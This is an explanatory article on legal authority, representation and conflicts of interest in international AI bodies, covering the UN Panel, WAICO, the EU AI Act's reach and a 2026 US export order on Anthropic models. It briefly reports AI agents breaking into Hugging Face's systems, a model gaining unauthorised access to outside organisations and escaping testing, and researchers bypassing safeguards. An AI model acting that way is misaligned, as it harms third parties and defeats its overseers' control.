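# Jurisdiction, representation and conflicts of interest in international AI institutions

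## What international AI institutions exist, and what is disputed about them?

International AI institutions are the organisations, treaties and recurring meetings through which governments study, coordinate or try to control artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Guey, Bougault and colleagues note in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) that researchers have counted more than a hundred of them. Most of the prominent ones are less than four years old. The case for having them is that a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems, while people almost everywhere use those systems or are affected by them.

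Governments and researchers disagree about which international AI body, if any, could hold legal authority across borders, and about how fairly it would represent developing and smaller states. They also disagree about how much influence AI companies would have over a body they fund, staff or supply with information.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

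A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. To join, a state usually signs the treaty and later ratifies it. A minister or ambassador signs to signal that the government intends to join, and the state commits itself by ratifying, often after a vote in its legislature. Its obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, which for most treaties with many members requires a minimum number of ratifications. A treaty that many states have signed may therefore not yet bind any of them, though news reports often don't distinguish between these steps.

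An *international organisation* is a body that states create, usually by treaty, and it has only the powers they give it. Those powers vary a lot, even within one organisation. The UN Security Council can make decisions that every member state must follow, while most resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, are recommendations.

*Soft law* covers declarations, codes and standards that are not legally binding but may still shape conduct. For example, a legislature may copy a voluntary code into a statute, or a company may follow one because its customers expect it to.

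### The main bodies

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Body | Start | Members | What it can do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | Created August 2025, experts appointed February 2026 | 40 experts | Assess evidence and publish reports | Advises only |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met July 2026 | UN member states, with civil society and academics taking part | Discuss policy | Advises only |
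| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding members | Promote cooperation and help countries build AI capacity, once it is running | Founding treaty, with China the first state to ratify |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | 21 signatories, of which one has ratified | Oblige its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on parties, but not yet in force |
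| Evaluation network (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | 2024 | Ten founding members | Connect the government institutes that test AI models | Advises only |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD countries and others that adhere | Set common principles | Soft law |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | Seven large advanced economies | Offer developers a voluntary code of conduct | Soft law |

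The UN bodies have the widest reach but the least power. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Panel in Resolution 79/325, following an idea from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The Panel's job is to give governments a common set of facts. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas ranging from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel also noted that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for the Panel's conclusions.

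Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later, on 6 and 7 July. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) see the Panel and the Dialogue as signs that countries are converging on an approach grounded in human rights. Their group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged the UN to set up an international panel, so they are not neutral observers. They also point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who announced a Global Fund for AI and several other projects in Geneva, is leaving office. Much of the follow-up will fall to his successor.

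Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam) signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 9 November, the ministry's spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*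 (2026). The spokesman also said that the organisation was still in preparation, so it has no record to judge yet.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the organisation's AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one, by the EU, on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen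 of the 21 signatories are members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

The convention also shows that treaties reach companies indirectly. Each party must address the risks from private companies' AI but has some choice about how. The EU has declared that it will use its own AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to private actors, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", as the Dutch Treaty Database records. Developers in Norway and Ukraine could therefore face quite different requirements under the same treaty.

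The evaluation network is more technical. It started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, according to an August 2026 article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. The best known of the institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, and it relies on the consent of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their models before release. Its tests can still change what companies do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and the released model had fixes for all of them.

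The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the G7 work through soft law. The OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima Process create no legal obligations for states and matter mainly as templates. The news site AlgeriaTech contrasts them with the Council of Europe's treaty, which is binding.

In December 2026, none of the bodies in the table could order a developer to delay, change or withdraw a model. Governments can do that where their own laws allow it.

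### The three disputes

The dispute over legal authority is about *jurisdiction*, the legal power of a state or body to make rules, decide cases or compel obedience. Lawyers call these prescriptive, adjudicative and enforcement jurisdiction, and a body can have one without the others. In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the breach in a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the Panel had no legal power to inspect OpenAI's systems or order the company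 to change anything.

Some governments try to fill this gap alone with *extraterritorial rules*, which apply to conduct outside their own territory. Other proposals would have states act together. These include the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and Canada's plan for a Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Any joint scheme would depend mainly on whether the states that host developers accept binding rules. It would also need those states to enforce its decisions, because an international organisation has no police force of its own.

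In the dispute over representation, few governments publicly reject the principle that every country should have a seat. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. But a small delegation with no AI specialists can easily have *formal representation*, meaning a seat, a vote or a national among the experts, without *effective representation*, meaning the ability to change what a body decides.

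Some evidence suggests that the existing bodies differ in whom they are built for. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI institutions and instruments by how they admit members and what they emphasise. One score, from 0 to 2, measured attention to closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the eight Western and like-minded bodies scored 0 and the other two scored 1, while the UN bodies, the African Union's AI strategy and WAICO all scored 2. These scores are the researchers' own readings of founding documents, and WAICO's is based on a plan, because they scored it before anyone had signed its agreement. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The entry rules need less interpretation. The G7 process, the Council of Europe convention and the evaluation network all select members partly by shared values, whereas the UN bodies are open to any state,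 as WAICO is designed to be.

People disagree about how much an international AI body gives up by admitting more members. A small group whose members already agree can write detailed rules but leaves out most of the world, while a body that admits everyone may agree on very little. Defenders of small groups consider this trade-off severe, but its severity depends partly on voting rules, which differ a good deal between international organisations.

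The dispute over *conflicts of interest* concerns cases where a private interest could bias a person's or body's official judgement, whether or not it does. *Capture* is worse and rarer, and means that a body regularly serves those it is meant to oversee. People often use the terms interchangeably, which confuses the argument, because evidence of a conflict of interest is not evidence of capture. The UK institute, for instance, hired top staff from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Granados Hernández argues in the CEPA article that this helped the institute win the companies' trust. A critic could see the same hiring as a warning, since people who came from a company may go back to it. Granados Hernández's own tie to Google is also relevant, though it does not make her wrong. She was a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, and her article praises an institute that tests Google's models.

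Ties also form between organisations. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on promoting human rights in the age of AI. Microsoft is also one of the companies whose conduct the Council's convention asks states to address. The agreement does not prove bias, and working with companies may be the only practical way to learn what their systems do. But it is hard to know how much of this contact a body can have before its judgement suffers, and outsiders can stop trusting it before that happens.

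Governments, as well as companies, can put pressure on scientific panels. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says any such panel has to balance two needs. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Rules that keep industry out would not reduce political influence, and giving governments more control over a panel could increase it.

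### How the disputes interact

An answer to one of these disputes tends to change the others, though people usually argue about them separately. Suppose the few states that host the leading developers set up a testing body among themselves. Its tests could bind the companies, because each member already has jurisdiction over those on its territory and could require a model to pass before release. But most of the people a dangerous model might harm would live in countries with no seat. The body would also need staff who can test frontier models, and many people with that skill work or have worked for the developers. A company's former engineers might then have more say in the results than most governments.

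The obvious ways to improve representation and reduce conflicts of interest have drawbacks. Giving every UN member state a vote would represent far more people, but the host states may refuse to use their powers to enforce decisions on which they can be outvoted. Barring anyone with recent industry ties would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also leave fewer people who can do the work. It could even hurt representation, since a country with few AI specialists may have nobody left to nominate. Funding could help by training independent experts from more countries, but the most likely donors are rich states and the AI developers themselves.

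## How far does one country's legal authority over AI reach beyond its borders?

A state can often make law for companies and people outside its territory, but it can rarely enforce that law there on its own. Much of the argument over national AI rules is about this gap, since a government may have the right to regulate a foreign developer but be unable to make it comply.

### Making rules and enforcing them

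International law sets different limits on three kinds of jurisdiction. A country exercises prescriptive jurisdiction when it bans the sale of untested AI models, adjudicative jurisdiction when its courts hear a claim against a company that sold one, and enforcement jurisdiction when it searches the company's offices or freezes its bank account. A country can pass a valid law and win a judgment under it but collect nothing if the company's staff and money are abroad.

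The classic case on these limits began in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck and sank a Turkish coal ship in international waters, killing eight Turkish citizens. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey on the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

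On enforcement, the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory without permission. Permission can come from a treaty or from the other government's consent in a particular case. This is still the law, so an EU inspector cannot enter a data center in Texas without American consent, even to check compliance with a valid EU rule.

The court was much more permissive about rule-making. It held that states may apply their laws and courts to people, property and acts abroad unless a specific rule forbids it, which lawyers have argued about ever since. Because shipping nations disliked the result, later treaties reversed it for collisions at sea, where only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may now prosecute. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice called the *Lotus* judgment "the high water mark of laissez-faire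 in international relations". The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law requires a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates. But the International Court of Justice has never overruled *Lotus*, and in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence it again asked only whether international law prohibited the declaration.

This disagreement has little practical effect for AI, because a government that wants to regulate a frontier developer can nearly always point to some connection to the developer. It is harder to say which connections are strong enough to justify regulation.

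### One model, four countries

In a hypothetical case, a US company trains a frontier model in a data centre in a Gulf state and sells access to it in Kenya. A customer in Nairobi uses the model to break into hospital computers in Bangladesh and shut them down. States have five main grounds for applying their law to events like these.

*Territory* is the oldest and least disputed ground. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including acts that start there and finish abroad, or the reverse. The Gulf state can therefore set security standards for the training. Kenya can regulate the sale and prosecute the customer. Bangladesh can treat the attack as a crime in its territory because the computers failed there. The *Lotus* court reasoned similarly when it treated the Turkish ship on which the victims died as if it were Turkish territory. The United States may also have a territorial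 claim if managers in California decided how to test the model and whom to sell it to.

*Nationality* lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States could require the American developer to run safety tests even though the training took place in the Gulf and no American bought access. If the developer sells through a Kenyan subsidiary, Kenya has the same kind of claim over the subsidiary, but not over its American parent. Some states also claim jurisdiction because a victim is one of their nationals. Other governments accept this mainly for terrorism and similarly serious crimes. Bangladesh doesn't need to rely on it here because the harm happened in its own territory.

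The *effects* ground reaches further than territory, because none of the conduct has to take place in the regulating state. American courts developed it in competition law. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), a federal appeals court applied US law to foreign producers who had agreed abroad to restrict their output, because they had intended to affect American imports and had succeeded. European governments objected for decades, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of the test in a case against the chipmaker Intel, requiring effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Bangladesh could use this ground against the developer, even though the developer did nothing there. Its main difficulty would be showing that the developer could have foreseen the attack. This would be much easier if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could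 break into hospital networks.

*Protection of the state* covers threats such as espionage and counterfeit currency, even when foreigners are responsible and nothing has happened on the state's territory yet. An attack on hospitals might qualify if it endangered national security, but an attack on Bangladesh's central bank or voting system would fit better. Governments judge for themselves what threatens them, so other states tend to interpret this ground narrowly.

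*Universality* allows any state to prosecute a crime it has no connection to, but only if the crime is on a short list that includes piracy, genocide, war crimes and torture. No treaty or settled custom adds misuse of an AI model to the list. If the customer had attacked the hospitals as part of an armed conflict, that could be a war crime, and even Norway or Chile could then try the customer. They could try the developer on the same ground only if it had knowingly helped.

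All four states may therefore legislate for some part of this case. Their ability to compel the company is much less equal.

| State | Best grounds for making rules | Practical hold over the US company |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nationality, and territory if managers acted there | Strong, because the company's offices, executives and bank accounts are within reach |
| Gulf state | Territory | Strong over the data centre, weak once the company has copied the model elsewhere |
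| Kenya | Territory | Limited to blocking the service or acting against a local subsidiary |
| Bangladesh | Territory and effects | Weak, unless the company has customers or assets there |

Even the Gulf state has less control over its data centre than it appears to. The centre probably runs on advanced American chips, which generally need a US export licence. The US government can attach conditions to that licence, which gives it some control over the data centre as well as the company.

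In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, an American company, over Facebook posts that, according to the claimants, fuelled killings in Ethiopia's civil war. Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered there. If the claimants win, they will still need a way to collect any damages.

Bangladesh would mostly have to ask other countries for help. It could request evidence from the United States and the customer's extradition from Kenya, but either country might refuse. The hospitals could sue the developer in Bangladesh and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. California and many other US states have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and penalties, so an American court would probably not enforce a Bangladeshi regulator's fine. Bangladesh faced similar difficulties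 after hackers stole $81 million from its central bank in 2016. The central bank had to sue a Philippine bank in New York, and US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 but have never had him in custody.

### The EU AI Act outside the EU

The EU has more leverage than Kenya or Bangladesh because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and they include every frontier model. Article 2 also covers companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A Kenyan firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German client could fall under the Act even if it sells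 no software in Germany.

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly when they sell in the EU, so its jurisdiction is mostly territorial, and a developer that dislikes the rules can stay out of the market. But the Act also regulates how a company builds, tests and secures its models. Much of that work happens in California, so a European rule can change what American engineers do.

The Act addresses the limits on enforcement by requiring non-EU providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU as the regulator's point of contact, as *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains. The representative must keep the model's technical documents for ten years and hand them over on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Article 91 of the Act also obliges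 the provider or its representative to answer formal requests for information (European Union, 2024). The fines fall on the provider, so the representative is useful mainly for receiving the regulator's requests.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce its risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) adds that the Office can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same paper describes dialogue with companies as the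 "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if needed.

By early December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal case. On 1 September it said it had sent requests for information, a preliminary step before any investigation, to more than 30 AI companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could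 open that month or slip to January.

It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers Constantin cites think it does not. They point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission can answer with Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which suggests that the law does cover some development. Still, a company becomes a provider only by offering a model in the EU. If the company never offered the escaped model there,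 the lawyers' reading looks stronger.

The answer matters beyond these two companies. If the Act does not cover testing, the EU could regulate a finished model but not the period when its developer first discovers what it can do. A dangerous model used only inside its developer's offices might never fall under the Act.

Staffing is another limit. The European Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the Office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026),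 but its role is advisory, so it cannot replace staff who run investigations.

The Commission also has to consider American retaliation. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. Such threats leave the EU's legal authority unchanged but make it riskier to use.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has shown that a host state can extend its authority much further, with much less paperwork. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg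 report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

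#### The legal basis

Lutnick used export-control law, which normally governs shipments of sensitive goods and technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if an item might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials call these notices "is-informed" letters. The department had regularly sent them to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

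International law was hardly an obstacle to the order, whose weak points were in American law. Three of the five grounds for jurisdiction supported it, because Anthropic is an American company, it was acting from American territory, and the government cited national security.

The main question is whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Mayer Brown notes that the US Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

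The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the concept of a *deemed export*. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology behind the answer. The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay finds this reply weak because a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable code, yet the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable code as a deemed export.

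Another, simpler problem is that the military-intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to everyone, including Canadians and the French.

Four members of Congress from both parties also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

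No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and Kessler encouraged companies to think so. When asked about a June executive order that invites developers to share models with the government before release, he answered that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't, which makes the voluntary scheme seem less voluntary.

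#### Users abroad

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could fall back on its other models, which stayed online. The loss was more serious for those who had built the newest models into their defences. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies also had to look for less visible connections, such as sales or coding tools that automatically sent requests to the newest model.

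Euronews (2026) reported a European Commission spokesperson as saying that models like these offered significant benefits, including for cyber-defence, but raised serious security concerns. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, was blunter. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the suspension as unilateral and without notice, and urged European states to make control over their digital dependencies a priority.

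#### The reversal

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same flaws. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Kessler told Congress the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, but he gave few details. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models it compared, so outsiders can check the comparison.

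Anthropic also promised the US government more early access to its models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government testing. Its account of how the order ended describes negotiations only with American officials and gives no role to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. American authorities switched off a product worldwide and then agreed the terms for its return with an American company.

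### Do national rules make an international body unnecessary?

Someone who thinks so could point to both of these cases, in which the EU and the United States got developers to respond without waiting for a treaty. The American order took effect within hours. Strict rules in a large market can also help people elsewhere. If a developer makes its model safer to satisfy the EU, it may sell the same version in Kenya, because maintaining two versions costs money. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. If it were reliable, most countries would not need to negotiate.

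Two valid laws can contradict each other. Suppose Lutnick had sent his letter in September, with the EU's new powers already in force, and the AI Office had demanded access to Fable 5 to evaluate it. Most of the Office's evaluators would be foreign nationals under American law. Without a US licence, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine for refusing access and an American prosecution for granting it. It would probably have obeyed the US government, which could put its executives in prison.

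Similarly, in 1982 President Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch subsidiary refused to deliver a French buyer's order, citing the American rules. A court in The Hague decided that neither nationality, protection of the state nor effects within the United States justified applying those rules to the company, and ordered it to deliver. Reagan lifted the embargo that November after European governments protested, but by then companies had spent months under contradictory orders.

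National rules are also hard to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in the country. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building an illegal database of faces. France, Italy and Greece had already fined it €20 million each. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU privacy law applies to it. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb complained that European authorities had found no way to enforce their penalties. These regulators are among the richest and best organised in the world, so Bangladesh would be unlikely to succeed against a similar company.

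A state can still block a service within its own borders. Italy did this to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after the companies behind it had told the privacy regulator that they did not operate in Italy. But blocking also takes the service away from local users, and it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, as many had with DeepSeek's. It does even less against a harm that starts abroad, because if Bangladesh blocked the developer's website, the customer in Nairobi would be unaffected.

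States that host no frontier developer also depend on rules that other governments write for their own reasons. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a developer can comply without asking how people might misuse its model in Bengali or Swahili. The American order was about national security. Kenya and Bangladesh might benefit from either policy, but only where their interests happen to match those of the EU or the United States. In June 2026 they could not have kept Fable 5 running, nor could they have switched it off if it had been truly dangerous and the US government had done nothing.

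So the claim holds up fairly well for the United States, partly for the EU and poorly for most other countries. A new global body wouldn't necessarily do better, since it too would depend on the host states for enforcement. Some of these problems may also have simpler remedies. Under a 1991 agreement, American and European competition authorities can ask each other to act against conduct on the other's territory. A similar deal on AI might let the AI Office rely on American test results instead of demanding its own access, which would avoid the licence problem. The EU can negotiate such a deal because it has a large market and a working regulator. But Bangladesh has much less to offer, and American officials would have little reason to investigate on its behalf.

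## Could the United Nations or a new treaty organisation hold legal authority over AI?

International law would allow states to give the United Nations or a new treaty organisation legal authority over AI, just as they have already given international bodies some authority over nuclear material, chemical factories and mining on the deep seabed. The hard part is getting the United States and China to accept a body that could give them orders.

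### Where an organisation's powers come from

A state can legislate on almost anything, but an international organisation's authority must come from its founding treaty, a principle lawyers call *conferral*. Because founding treaties don't list every power an organisation needs, courts also recognise *implied powers*. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation, but the Charter does not say whether the organisation can bring a claim against a state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that it could, because an organisation has the powers essential to its duties even when no article lists them. The UN sent people on dangerous missions, so it needed to be able to protect them.

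The same court set a limit in 1996, when it refused by eleven votes to three to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had asked in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. It argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, so prevention was the only useful response. But a UN agency may ask for legal advice only on questions that arise within its own activities. The WHO could study what radiation does to people and help hospitals prepare, but the injuries would be the same whether or not using the weapon was lawful. The court added that UN agencies divide their work by subject and that arms control belongs to the UN itself. On the same day, it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

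The 1996 opinion settled only who may ask the court for advice, but its reasoning concerns the powers of agencies in general. That reasoning would be an obstacle for any existing agency that tried to take charge of AI.

Several UN agencies can regulate or advise on AI within their own fields. The WHO can recommend standards for software that reads X-rays. The International Civil Aviation Organization can set safety standards for AI in cockpits, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) can do technical work on the networks that AI systems use. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, went further in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI, but issuing a recommendation takes much less authority than making a binding rule.

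Suppose a frontier model could help people design a dangerous virus. The WHO's constitution lets it make binding regulations to prevent diseases from spreading between countries, and it might use that power to require governments to check orders for synthetic DNA. The WHO would find it much harder to justify ordering a developer to stop training the model. The model would also write software and draft contracts, so whether a company may build it is a question well outside public health.

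Members could solve this by amending the agency's constitution. Amendments to the WHO constitution take effect for every member once two-thirds have accepted them, including the members that voted against. But members that object can leave. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December.

### States that stay out, and companies

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them, however many others have joined. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it does not bind them. A treaty rule can later bind states that haven't joined if states in general come to follow it as customary law, but a state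 that has objected from the start is usually exempt.

Treaty members can still press other countries to join by restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its parties to stop trading the chemicals it restricted with countries that had not joined. Every UN member has since joined. Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. That would put pressure on most countries but little on the United States, whose companies design the best chips.

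Treaties normally reach companies only through national law, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. A German chemical manufacturer must admit international inspectors because Germany joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and wrote that duty into German law. UN sanctions work in much the same way, with the Security Council listing a company and national authorities freezing its funds.

The International Seabed Authority comes closest to regulating companies directly. It manages minerals on the seabed beyond national waters and signs exploration contracts with mining companies, although a member state has to sponsor each company. An AI body could copy this by licensing large training runs in return for access to the developer's records. But the United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with contracts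 from the Authority, applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed under American law. An AI developer that disliked its licence conditions could similarly seek permission from a country outside the treaty.

### What the General Assembly and the Security Council can do

A General Assembly resolution is the easiest route, since it needs no ratification and no state can veto it. The Assembly used one to create the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly can set up further bodies, fund them from the UN budget and ask governments to cooperate with them, but it cannot give them powers over states or companies that it does not have itself. Implied powers, which cover only what a body needs to do its job, would not help the Panel much, because it can write reports without forcing anyone to hand over documents.

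Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes in an analysis of the WAICO agreement that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. That is true of the Panel and the Dialogue as they stand, but the General Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty. It did so for cybercrime in 2019 and five years later adopted a convention, which states then had to ratify.

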